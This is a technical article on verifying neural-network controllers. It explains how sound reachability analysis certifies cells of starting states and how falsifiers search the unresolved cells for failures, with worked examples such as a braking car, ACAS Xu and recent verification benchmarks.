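# Using Safety Proofs to Narrow the Search for Failures in Learned Controllers

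## Failure search, safety proof and the region that neither has settled

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a machine's state at short intervals and sends back commands. Engineers train such controllers for vehicles, robot arms and power systems. Because the controller's behaviour comes from training, there are no hand-written rules to check for mistakes. Engineers can instead run the controller in simulation many times and look for a run that ends badly, or compute a set that contains everything the controlled machine could do and check that set for danger. Some methods combine the two. A quick proof step removes the starting conditions it can show are safe, and the simulations concentrate on the rest.

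### The closed loop

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) includes the case of a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and has to brake in time. The car's state consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. Every 0.05 seconds the controller chooses a braking force, which produces some deceleration a. The distance then becomes d − 0.05v, the speed becomes v − 0.05a, and the controller chooses again based on the new state. The controller and the car form a *closed loop*, because each step's output feeds into the next. In general notation, if π is the controller and f the physics, the state x becomes f(x, π(x)), which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes as a single map g(x). Other papers call a closed loop that contains a neural network a neural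 feedback loop, a neural network control system or, as in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a neural feedback system.

A safety question about a closed loop needs four more things:

- The *starting states*. For the car, these are distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second.
- The *disturbances*, meaning whatever can differ between two runs from the same start: the weather, say, or the look of the vehicle ahead.
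- The *horizon*, the number of time steps over which anyone asks about safety.
- The *safety requirement*. The distance must not reach zero before the speed does.

A controller can behave acceptably at every step and still fail, because small errors add up over a long run. A car that brakes slightly too gently each time hits the obstacle, even though no single command looks wrong. Checking only whether the network ever picks a bad command can therefore miss such failures. That check is simpler, however, and its tools are more mature, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026).

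### Searching for a failure

A *falsifier* is a program that searches simulations for a trajectory that breaks the safety requirement. It chooses a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, runs the closed loop to the horizon, and checks the result. A run that breaks the requirement is a counterexample. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that safety requirements suit this method because they forbid some bad event, so a single run in which the event happens refutes them. The falsifier needs no access to the inside of the controller, so it still works on networks far too large to analyse.

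The simplest falsifier draws starts and disturbances at random. When failures are rare, nearly all of its runs find none, so most falsifiers use a *robustness score*, a number that is positive when a trajectory meets the requirement, negative when it violates it, and further from zero the larger the margin. For the car, the score could be the gap that remains when it has stopped. Requirements with several parts need a rule for combining them. In one of Corso and colleagues' examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The pair is safe at any instant if either margin holds, so the usual score takes the larger of the two margins at each instant, then the smallest of those values over the flight. Aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 vertically score max(−200, 50) = 50, which is safe. At 400 and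 60 feet they score max(−100, −40) = −40, a violation.

Given a score, the search for a failure becomes a minimisation. Abbas and Fainekos (2011), in *Linear Hybrid System Falsification Through Descent*, describe the basic cycle: pick a starting state, simulate for a bounded time, measure how close the trajectory came to the unsafe set, and use that to decide where to start next. Their contribution is a method for the last step. For systems with simple enough equations, they compute a direction in which to shift the start so that the trajectory passes closer to the unsafe set. On a model of an electrical transmission line with 81 state variables, this led from a safe run to a failing one. Descent can get stuck at a start that comes closer to failure than its neighbours without failing, so they run it inside a random search over the whole space.

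Other falsifiers build trajectories piece by piece. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from robot motion planning that grows a tree of partial runs. Each new test extends or alters an old one, so only the changed part needs simulating. They tried it on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller. Reinforcement learning can also train an opponent to choose disturbances that make the controller fail.

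None of these programs can show that no failure exists. Suppose that one starting state in ten thousand leads to a crash. The chance that 5,000 independent random starts miss all of them is 0.9999 to the power 5,000, or about 61 per cent. A guided search may do much better, but nobody can say how much better without knowing where the failures are. Corso and colleagues allow that confidence grows as samples accumulate, and a probability model of the starts and disturbances makes it possible to estimate from the samples how often the system fails, but neither proves that there are no failures. Complete coverage would take a prohibitive or infinite number of runs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) that falsification gives no guarantee when it finds no counterexample.

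### Proving that there is none

A falsifier works on single states, while *reachability analysis* works on sets of them. For each step up to the horizon, it computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states under any allowed disturbance. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no trajectory from those starting states fails.

The exact reachable set is usually too expensive to compute when a network is in the loop, so practical tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. Suppose the car starts at a distance between 20.4 and 21.0 metres and a speed between 9.9 and 10.2 metres per second, and that bounds on the network's output put the deceleration between 2 and 3 metres per second squared throughout. After one step the distance lies between 20.4 − 0.51 = 19.89 and 21.0 − 0.495 = 20.505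 metres, and the speed between 9.75 and 10.10. This new box contains every state the car can reach from the first box, but also some it cannot. A car at 20.505 metres must have started at the lowest speed, 9.9, and would now be doing at most 9.8, yet the box includes a car at that distance doing 10.10. The next step begins from the whole box, including the unreachable states, so the over-approximation tends to get looser as the horizon grows.

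A failed proof does not show danger, because the over-approximation may touch the unsafe region only at states that no real trajectory visits. In an extreme case, Cai and colleagues divided the car's starting states into a grid of 100 by 100 boxes and first tried to prove safety one control step at a time, rounding the reachable set outwards to whole boxes after each step. This method proved no box safe, not even the one farthest from the obstacle with the car almost at a standstill. A car in that box moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, and the box is 60 centimetres wide. But a car at the edge nearest the obstacle can cross into the next box, and the rounding then includes every position in that box, including its own nearest edge. This repeats until the computed set reaches the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues rounded only after every second step, they could prove the same box safe.

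When a result is inconclusive, the standard remedy is to split the set of starting states and try again on the smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter. Li and colleagues' tool does this for tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. But in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, as Marzari and colleagues stress, so someone has to decide when to stop splitting.

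### Three verdicts

A falsifier can show that a controller is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe, and a reachability analysis that fails to prove safety leaves the question open. To track what both methods have established, the starting states are divided into pieces called *cells*, usually boxes, and each cell is put in one of three groups. A *certified cell* is one for which a sound analysis has proved that no trajectory starting in it fails within the horizon. An analysis is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it analysed. A *falsified cell* is one with at least one known failing trajectory, and an *unresolved cell* is one that is neither certified nor falsified. On Cai and colleagues' grid of 10,000 cells, with one version of the controller, simulation falsified 3,463 cells and the best proof method certified 2,669, leaving 3,868 unresolved.

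Certifying a cell means proving that every starting state in it is safe, but a single starting state that leads to failure is enough to falsify it, so a falsified cell may be safe almost everywhere. Counting falsified cells therefore tends to overstate how much of the space is dangerous. Splitting a falsified cell may yield smaller cells that an analysis can certify.

Bounds can sometimes prove failure as well as safety. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the robustness score for a whole set of behaviours at once. It labels the set SAFE if the lower bound is positive, UNSAFE if the upper bound is negative, and UNCERTAIN if zero lies between them. UNSAFE means that every behaviour in the set fails, a much stronger claim than "falsified", which can mean that only one does. UNSAFE sets still go to the falsifier, because an engineer who has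 to repair the system wants a specific failing run to look at, and the falsifier should find one almost at once. Li and colleagues' verifier instead returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", so a reader comparing results across tools has to check whether the label for failure means that one trajectory fails or that all of them do.

### The combined procedure

Details differ a good deal between methods, but the outline is this:

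1. Fix the model of the closed loop, the starting states, the range of the disturbances, the horizon and the safety requirement.
2. Divide the starting states into cells.
3. Run a cheap, sound reachability analysis on each cell, and mark as certified those whose over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe region up to the horizon.
4. Take the certified cells out of the search. Split some of the others and repeat step 3 on the parts, for as long as this seems worth the computing time.
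5. Run the falsifier on what remains, starting where the bounds look worst, and mark a cell as falsified when a failing trajectory turns up in it.
6. Stop when the budget runs out, and report the unresolved cells along with the other two kinds.

Simulation can also come before proof. Cai and colleagues treat only the cells where simulation found no crash as candidates for proof, which makes sense when a simulation takes much less computation than a proof attempt. Tsujio and colleagues study a system whose controller is ordinary code and whose model of the physics is a neural network. They partition the possible sequences of branches the code can take, instead of dividing the starting states into boxes. With k branches and a horizon of H steps, there are k^H sequences, and a proof that eliminates one early branch also eliminates every sequence that continues from it.

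The procedure also provides a consistency check without extra work. If a falsifier finds a failing run inside a certified cell, either the proof tool has a bug or the simulator does not match the analysed model.

### The same idea in software testing

Software engineers had worked out much of this before anyone applied it to learned controllers. A program verifier that runs out of time has often proved part of the program correct, but the usual practice was to discard this partial proof and test the whole program. In *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* (2015), Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim proposed keeping it. Their verifier records which execution paths it has proved safe, then builds a "residual program" that contains only the other paths. This program goes to an ordinary test generator. They proved that the original program is safe exactly when the residual program is. A second construction,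 which instead deletes statements that don't affect the unproved checks, has the weaker guarantee that if the reduced program is safe, so is the original.

The timings were mixed. On five of seven small programs, a partial proof followed by testing took less time than a complete proof. But on four of the seven, testing was fastest when it ignored the partial proof and covered the whole program, because building the residual program took more time than it saved. Removing the proved paths made one program grow from 939 to 1,142 control locations and raised the number of tests it needed from 48 to 79. Czech and colleagues attribute the timing results to a test generator that handles large programs well and a slow construction step. This is plausible, but seven programs are too few to confirm it.

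*Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2016) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the proofs themselves rest on unchecked assumptions. Practical program analysers often assume, for instance, that a sum never exceeds the largest value the computer can store. A proof based on such an assumption does not cover the runs that violate it, so a test generator that skips everything "proved" will miss those runs. In the paper's technique, the analyser writes its assumptions into the program, and a test stops early only if the assumptions behind the proof hold in that run. In the paper's example, a bank-deposit routine, the only remaining test is the one in which the balance overflows. Over 101 methods, the technique cut the number of tests by up to 19.2 per cent. On the 72 methods where every variant covered the unproved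 runs equally well, it cut testing time by up to 52.4 per cent.

Each of these studies raises a question about learned controllers. The first, from Czech and colleagues' timings, is how much search time a proof step saves after subtracting its own running time. The second, from the overflowing bank balance, is what a list of certified, falsified and unresolved cells lets anyone conclude about a real car, when the proofs hold for a model of the car and for the disturbances somebody thought to include.

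## Proving that a whole cell of starting states is safe

The search time a proof step saves depends on how much computation it needs to certify a cell and how many safe cells it fails to certify. Both depend largely on how the analysis propagates a whole range of values through the controller and then the physics.

### One step by hand

Suppose a system has one state variable x, which starts somewhere between −1 and 1. Its controller is a single *ReLU*, the function max(0, x), which returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The next state is x − ReLU(x), any state at or below −0.75 is unsafe, and the horizon is one step. Positive starts move to 0 and negative ones stay where they are, so the starts that fail are exactly those from −1 to −0.75. Real controllers are networks that combine hundreds or thousands of ReLUs or similar functions with weighted sums, and nobody can read the answer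 off them like this, but in this example we can check the methods against the known answer.

Every state in the cell [−0.5, 0.5] is safe, but interval arithmetic, the simplest form of *bound propagation*, cannot prove it. This method computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the computed range for the next state runs from −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 to 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which overlaps the unsafe region. The next state could equal −1 only if x were both −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible value because it subtracts the two ranges as if they were independent, although both come from the same x.

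Linear bounds keep x in the formula until the end. On a cell from l to u, with l negative and u positive, ReLU lies between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

For [−0.5, 0.5] the upper line is 0.5x + 0.25. The next state is then at least x − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x − 0.25, which is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals −0.5. The next state is also at most x − αx = (1 − α)x. With α = 0 that can reach 0.5, while with α = 1 it is 0 everywhere. The best slope thus gives [−0.5, 0], which is the exact range, and certifies the cell. (Any other slope would have certified it too, because the danger lies below and α only moves the upper end. With an unsafe region above, the choice would matter.)

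In a large network, the tool draws such a pair of lines for every ReLU whose input could have either sign, with a separate α for each ReLU. Every choice of slopes gives valid bounds (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*), so a program can adjust thousands of slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bounds without invalidating the proof. A ReLU whose input keeps one sign across the cell needs no approximation, because its output is always x or always 0. This is one reason smaller cells are easier to certify.

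Dividing the range from −1 to 1 into four cells of width 0.5 shows the effect:

| Cell | Next state, intervals | Next state, linear bounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.5] | [−1, −0.5] | [−1, −0.5] | not certified |
| [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5, 0] | certified |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | certified |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | certified |

At this width, even intervals are enough to certify three of the four cells. A single simulation from the middle of the remaining cell, at −0.75, fails immediately, which changes that cell's status from unresolved to falsified.

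Splitting that cell again helps only partly. Every start in [−1, −0.75] fails, and [−0.75, −0.5] still cannot be certified because it includes one unsafe point, −0.75. After another halving, [−0.625, −0.5] can be certified but [−0.75, −0.625] cannot. Some cell always touches the border between safe and failing starts, although each halving also halves the safe part left uncertified. In one dimension, the border is a point and each halving adds one cell. With more variables, the border is a curve or a surface, and the number of small cells along it grows with every round.

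### Why the error grows with the horizon

As with the braking car, the overestimate grows as the example runs longer. Interval arithmetic starting from the cell [−0.5, 0.5] gives [−1, 0.5] after one step, [−1.5, 0.5] after two and [−2, 0.5] after three, although no trajectory from this cell goes below −0.5.

Boxes cause a further loss of precision in systems with several variables, even if the arithmetic inside each step is exact. Suppose the physics only rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. An upright square of starting states keeps its size as it rotates, but the smallest upright box around it after one step has sides √2 (about 1.41) times as long. If the analysis replaces the set with such a box after every step, the box is 16 times too wide in both directions after eight steps, when every trajectory is back where it began. Researchers call this the wrapping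 effect.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, proved a limit on how large the error can become in one common kind of box analysis. Slightly simplified, it is

error at time t ≤ e^(ct) · w + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c) · (aε + bd).

Here w is the width of the starting cell, ε is the slack in the bounds on the network, and d is the range of the disturbances. The factors a and b measure how strongly the commands and the disturbances act on the state. The important quantity is c, the fastest rate at which the boxes expand along the way. If c is negative, the error due to the cell's width dies out, so a controller that pulls trajectories together can be fairly easy to certify over a long horizon. If c is positive, every term grows exponentially. With c equal to 1 per second, the first term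 multiplies the starting width by 148 in five seconds, and halving the cell offsets only about 0.7 seconds (ln 2) of that growth. This is a worst case, and c can be lower on a smaller cell, but it explains why splitting helps less as the horizon lengthens.

### Step by step, unrolled, or backward

Akinwande and colleagues call the box-by-box method used so far concrete reachability. Each step takes roughly the same amount of computation, but every box discards the relations between variables and between time steps.

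An unrolled analysis instead treats several steps as one long formula and bounds the final state directly in terms of the starting state. In the rotation example, eight turns of 45 degrees combine into no turn at all, and linear bounds on the combined formula return the original square exactly. The drawback is that the formula contains a copy of the controller and the physics for every step. The tool also needs a range for the input of each ReLU before it can draw the lines around it. In symbolic reachability, the method of Akinwande and colleagues, a quick step-by-step pass supplies these ranges for the later copies. Their program runs step by step by default and unrolls only to tighten the sets at which the safety check fails.

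Backward analysis starts from the unsafe region and computes which states could lead into it, one step at a time, back to time zero. Every starting state outside the resulting set is safe. In the one-variable example, the only states that end up at or below −0.75 are the ones already there, so a single backward step certifies every start above −0.75 without any cells. Backward analysis is attractive when the unsafe region is small and the set of possible starts is large. But networks are hard to run backward, because many different inputs can produce the same command. The backward set must also contain every state that could fail, so any overestimate adds safe starts to the set and leaves them uncertified. Physics that draws trajectories together in forward time also spreads them apart in reverse, so if each forward step halves the distance between two states, each backward step doubles it.

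*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) combines the forward and backward directions for controllers that are decision trees. A tree picks an action by comparing one variable at a time with a threshold, so it divides the state space into boxes with one fixed action in each. The forward analysis records the actions that led to each set of states. When a set reaches the unsafe region, the program takes the unsafe part and reverses the recorded actions one by one to find an earlier region where the failure may have begun. König and colleagues retrain the controller from these regions and don't use them to certify anything, but a falsifier could also start its runs there.

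### Splitting cells and what it costs

Dividing the range of each of n state variables into N pieces makes N^n cells. With ten pieces per variable, two variables give 100 cells, six give a million and twelve give a trillion.

An early large case is the analysis of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020). In the version they analysed, neural networks of about 3 megabytes in total replace lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes. Once a second, the controller chooses one of five commands: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. An encounter begins when another aircraft appears 8,000 feet away, and it counts as a collision if the two come within 500 feet of each other in the next 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle on which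 the other aircraft can first appear into 629 arcs of 80 feet, and that aircraft's possible headings into 316 slices of 0.01 radians, which makes 198,764 cells.

Their analysis encloses the aircraft's motion at every instant, including between commands. It then bounds the network's five scores, the lowest of which decides the command. When the scores' ranges overlap, more than one command is possible, and the analysis has to follow each one. This could multiply the number of boxes by five every second, so whenever there are more than five, the program repeatedly merges the two closest boxes that share a command until five remain. Merging loosens the bounds but keeps the running time proportional to the horizon.

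When the program could not prove a cell safe, it halved the cell in three coordinates, giving eight smaller cells, and then split any it still could not prove safe once more in the same way. This could have required up to about 14.5 million analyses. The run took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores and certified 90.3 per cent of the starting states. It certified only around 75 per cent when the other aircraft approached from ahead on the left or right, compared with 85 to 100 per cent elsewhere, and those regions took around fifty times as long or more. Clavière and colleagues had neither proved safety nor found a collision for the remaining 9.7 per cent of states. They did not run a falsifier, but named that as future work.

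Both aircraft also flew at fixed speeds, 700 and 600 feet per second. Splitting each speed into just ten ranges would have raised the number of cells to almost 20 million and, at the same rate, the time needed from 12 days to more than three years.

A verifier can use fewer cells by splitting them later and only where it helps. Harapanahalli and colleagues follow a box part of the way through a control step, estimate how wide it will be at the end, and go back to split it only if it would exceed a set width. They also reuse a large box's network bounds for the smaller boxes inside it, because bounding the network usually takes the most computation. On a vehicle with four state variables, adaptive splitting took 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 for splitting everything at the start, and produced a slightly smaller final set. Reusing network bounds at the second level of splitting cut the time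 to 1.6 seconds, but the final set had more than twice the volume. Even with these methods, splitting a box along all n axes still produces 2^n boxes.

### CLIPPER and the 2025 benchmarks

CLIPPER, a program from September 2026 by Akinwande and colleagues, applies linear bounds to the physics as well as to the network. For each nonlinear term in the equations of motion, it starts with upper and lower values on a grid of points, then fits one plane above the upper values and another below the lower values. The program shifts each plane until it clears all the grid values, so any tilt gives a valid bound, just as any α does for a ReLU. Gradient descent can then improve the tilt.

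If the bounds do not settle the question, CLIPPER uses *branch and bound*, which splits the problem, bounds each part, discards the parts that the bounds settle, and splits the rest again. CLIPPER can divide the range of a state variable, either at the start or at a later time step, or treat the positive and negative inputs of one ReLU as separate cases. It chooses the split that it estimates will tighten the bound most. In the benchmark runs, it never chose to split a ReLU. The controller of a small wheeled vehicle called Unicycle, for instance, has 500 ReLUs, but only 7 of them had inputs of uncertain sign in the first pass, and most of the slack in the bounds came from the physics.

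The benchmarks are 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, a yearly competition for verification tools. CLIPPER solved ten. On four of the 12, the requirement is false, and "solved" means only that the tool computed a reachable set. CLIPPER certified the requirement on six of the other eight. The table compares CLIPPER on those eight with CORA, the strongest of the five other tools tested.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
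|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA 1 (a cart steadied by a rotating actuator) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | not certified |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not certified | not certified |
| 2D spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not certified | not certified |

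None of the other tools certified the quadrotor or the docking problem either. Docking has only four state variables and linear physics, so dimension alone does not explain the failures. Akinwande and colleagues say CORA's lead on Unicycle and the two navigation problems probably comes from the wrapping effect. The vehicle turns in all three problems. CORA encloses its states in zonotopes, whose slanted sides can turn with it, while CLIPPER uses upright boxes and has to split more often to compensate. The older approach of encoding the whole problem for an integer-programming solver took far longer on Unicycle, at 3,941 seconds with one tool and 16,348 with another.

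These times are for very different starting sets, some of them tiny. The starting set for the Unicycle problem is a box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and in speed. Covering a 10 by 10 area for just one such narrow range of headings and speeds would take 40,000 boxes, or about 37 days at 79 seconds each. The proofs are also for discrete-time versions of the problems, so unlike Clavière and colleagues' proofs, they do not cover what happens between time steps.

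Akinwande and colleagues tested whether splitting at later time steps is worth the trouble. With 96 pieces in either case, it gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting states alone, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer. For a map of certified cells, however, splitting the start has an advantage that this comparison leaves out. Each certified piece of the start counts even when its neighbours fail, whereas a split at a later step helps only if all the pieces pass. Which is better depends on whether the cell as a whole is likely to be safe. (CLIPPER also went to work on the braking cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved, a case with a section of its own below.)

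### How many safe cells go uncertified

Clavière and colleagues could not tell how many of their uncertified cells were actually safe. In November 2026, König and colleagues measured this for their decision trees by running simulations from every region they had failed to certify.

The task was MountainCarContinuous, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to climb out. A run fails if the car does not reach the goal within 200 steps. König and colleagues divided the starting positions into 1,024 regions for each of six controllers. Of the 6,144 regions in total, they certified 3,407 and failed to certify 2,737. They then ran 1,024 simulations from each uncertified region and found at least one failure in 2,698 of these regions (98.6 per cent), leaving 39 unresolved. No controller had more than 18 unresolved regions, so loose bounds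 reduced the share of certified starts by at most 1.8 percentage points for any controller.

That is an excellent result, but the problem makes it easier to achieve. The car always starts at rest, so only its starting position varies, over a range of just 0.2. Each region is therefore about 0.0002 wide. Dividing four variables just as finely would take about a trillion regions. A decision tree's fixed actions are also easier to bound than a network's output.

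The same study has a harder case, CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright and all four state variables vary at the start. The whole starting set was one box. In a single step, the median excess in the computed boxes was at most 0.02 per cent of their width. But when a box slightly overlaps a neighbouring region of the tree, the analysis has to add a piece that takes the other action, and this piece follows a path that perhaps no real trajectory takes. To see how much this matters, König and colleagues divided the part of the starting box that led to the first apparent failure into 16 smaller parts. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller parts proved safe past that step, so loose bounds had caused the apparent failure.

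Other proofs on CartPole failed for controllers that were in fact unsafe. The analysis could not certify one tree for 200 steps, even though its average score was nearly perfect. König and colleagues tried 100 million random starts and found 12 from which the tree failed. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

### Certifying a neighbourhood from one simulation

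Simulation can also provide part of the proof. Suppose that, at every moment up to the horizon, any two trajectories are at most K times as far apart as they were at the start. If a simulated trajectory stays at least a distance r from the unsafe region, then every starting state closer than r/K to the simulated one is also safe, because its trajectory always stays less than r from the simulated trajectory.

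In the one-variable example, K is 1 because x − ReLU(x) never moves two states further apart. A run from 0.5 goes to 0, which is 0.75 from the nearest unsafe state, so the run certifies every start between −0.25 and 1.25. A run from −0.4 stays there, 0.35 from the nearest unsafe state, and certifies every start between −0.75 and −0.05. Together the two runs cover every safe start, including those near the border that the four cells missed. A run from −0.9 is a counterexample. Each simulation returns either a failure or a certified neighbourhood, and the search can move on to starts that no neighbourhood covers.

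Deng and Julius (2015), in *Safe Neighborhood Computation for Hybrid System Verification*, built this idea into STRONG, a toolbox for systems that switch between modes of motion. Within each mode, the tool measures the gap between two trajectories with a distance chosen so that the gap never grows over time, so K is 1 in that measure. Switching between modes is the difficult part. An earlier version of the method certified only starting states whose trajectories go through the same sequence of modes as the simulated one. If the simulated trajectory passed close to a different switch, the neighbourhood shrank to almost nothing, even when the unsafe region was far away.

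Deng and Julius solved this by also simulating what would happen if the nearby switch did occur. If that branch is also safe, the switch no longer limits the neighbourhood. In their example, this increased the radius about twelvefold, from 0.0042 to 0.0515. They also proved that the radii stay above some positive minimum exactly when all trajectories from the starting set, including such branches, avoid the unsafe region and its edge. A finite number of simulations can then certify the entire set. However, STRONG handles only linear physics within each mode and does not support neural networks.

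With a network in the loop, it is hard to find a K that is both proved and small. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu show that the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most (L_u·L_n·δ + 1)·e^(L_x·δ) during one control step of length δ. L_n is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it, and L_u and L_x are the corresponding constants of the physics for commands and states. With modest values of L_n = 10, L_u = L_x = 1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 2.2 per step, and K is nearly 8 million after 20 steps. If a simulation misses the obstacle by a metre, this K proves safety only for starting states within about an eighth of a micrometre of the simulated one.

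A more accurate bound on the network's Lipschitz constant helps. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) computes such bounds in advance, in the directions that matter for the reachable set, by solving a convex optimisation problem. The bounds give an immediate but rough enclosure of the reachable states, which branch and bound then tightens by splitting the cell. The enclosure is sound because the bounds are proved.

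Zhang and colleagues' own tool, DeepNNC, takes K from the simulations instead. To find the lowest value a state variable can reach from a cell, it first simulates from the cell's two ends. If the slope is at most K, the value in between cannot be lower than the average of the two results minus K times half the cell's width. The tool next simulates from the point where this lower bound could be reached, splits the cell there, and continues with whichever part has the lowest bound. It stops when the lowest bound and the lowest simulated value nearly agree.

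On the cell [−0.5, 0.5] of the one-variable example, with K = 1, simulations from the two ends give −0.5 and 0, so the bound is −0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75, just too low to certify the cell. The outcome could be that low only at x = −0.25. A simulation from there gives −0.25, which raises the bound on both parts of the cell to −0.5. This equals the value already found at x = −0.5, so the search ends after three runs with the exact minimum. Each new run starts where the outcome could still be worst, which is also a sensible place to look for a failure.

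DeepNNC treats the controller as a black box, so it works with any network with a bounded slope. On average, it ran 37 times faster than Sherlock, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than ReachNN*, three tools that approximate the network with polynomials or similar models. However, it handles n variables by nesting one such search inside another, so k runs per variable become k^n runs in total.

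The weak point is the value of K, which DeepNNC estimates by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring simulated points by a safety factor greater than 1. With enough points, this estimate exceeds the true constant, but after only a few it may not. If both ends of a cell give the same result, the estimated slope is zero and the bound equals the simulated value. The search would then stop at once, even if a narrow band of starts in between led to a crash. Zhang and colleagues prove that their bounds are valid whenever the search stops, but the proof assumes that the slope estimate is not too low. A cell is therefore not certified if K is only estimated, however many simulations were run.

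## Aiming the search at the cells that remain

When bound propagation fails to certify a cell, the failed calculation can still help a falsifier. In the braking car example, suppose a cell covers distances d between 20.4 and 21.0 metres and speeds v between 9.9 and 10.2 metres per second, and an unrolled analysis proves that the gap left when the car has stopped is at least d − 4v + 20 metres. This formula is lowest in the cell at d = 20.4 and v = 10.2, where it gives −0.4, so the analysis does not certify the cell.

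The value −0.4 measures how far the proof fell short, and a program can compare it with the values for other cells. It occurs with the car at its closest and fastest, which is a sensible place to start a simulation. The coefficients can also guide how to split the cell. Across the cell, d changes the formula's value by 0.6 and v changes it by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the usual splitting rule in Li and colleagues' verifier would halve the range of speeds. In the slower half, the gap is at least 20.4 − 40.2 + 20 = 0.2 metres, which certifies that half and removes it from the search.

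A falsifier can therefore use proof attempts to skip certified cells, visit the others in order of their bounds, and start a local search in each of those at the point where the bound is worst.

### Skipping certified cells

Only this first use requires a sound analysis. If a program wrongly skips a cell, it will miss any failure inside. A misleading rank or a poor starting point wastes simulations but doesn't permanently hide failures, provided that the program eventually searches every unresolved cell.

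A falsifier that draws starts at random can easily skip the certified cells by picking one of the remaining cells with probability proportional to its size, then picking a random point in that cell. Clavière and colleagues certified 90.3 per cent of the starting states in their aircraft encounters. If any of the remaining 9.7 per cent lead to collisions, a random start from that group is about ten times as likely to lead to one as a random start from the whole set.

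Optimisers have more trouble, because removing the certified cells leaves holes in the search space and may split it into separate pieces. Descent of the kind Abbas and Fainekos use moves the starting point in small steps towards lower robustness scores. If a band of certified cells lies between the current starting point and a failing one, an optimiser that is not allowed to enter the band gets stuck at its edge.

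One remedy is to let the optimiser cross certified cells, although some simulations will then be run where no failure is possible. Another is to run a separate local search in every remaining cell. Li and colleagues' verifier does this with projected gradient descent, which takes a step downhill and then moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Finding that point in a box only requires clipping each variable to its range, but it can be hard in a box full of holes. Thousands of cells then need thousands of searches, so a falsifier with a limited budget needs a way to rank the cells.

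### Ranking the others by their bounds

A cell can have a low bound because it is dangerous or because the arithmetic is loose. Starting with the lowest bound therefore targets the cell furthest from a proof, which may not be the most dangerous one.

In the one-variable example, this rule picks the wrong cell first. The next state is x − ReLU(x), and states at or below −0.75 are unsafe. The starting states are split into two cells, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and interval arithmetic is run for two steps from each. On [−1, 0] the ReLU always returns zero, so the computed range stays at [−1, 0] and extends 0.25 into the unsafe region. On [0, 1] the range grows to [−1, 1] and then to [−2, 1], which extends 1.25 into the unsafe region. The falsifier therefore searches [0, 1] first under this rule, even though every start there moves to 0 and none fails, while a quarter of the starts in [−1, 0] fail.

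*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) distinguishes "mixed" cells, which contain both safe and failing starts, from "loose" cells, whose bounds are too wide. No analysis can certify an entire mixed cell as safe, so it should be split along the border between safe and failing starts. A loose cell should be split along the variable that most changes the controller's commands. It is not possible to tell which kind a cell is from the bound alone, but a few simulations may help, since a single failure shows that the cell is not merely loose.

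Ranking by the bound alone also favours large cells, because bounds are generally looser on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, point out that verifiers usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first. This tends to build a wide, shallow tree, while the counterexamples are in small subproblems deep in the tree.

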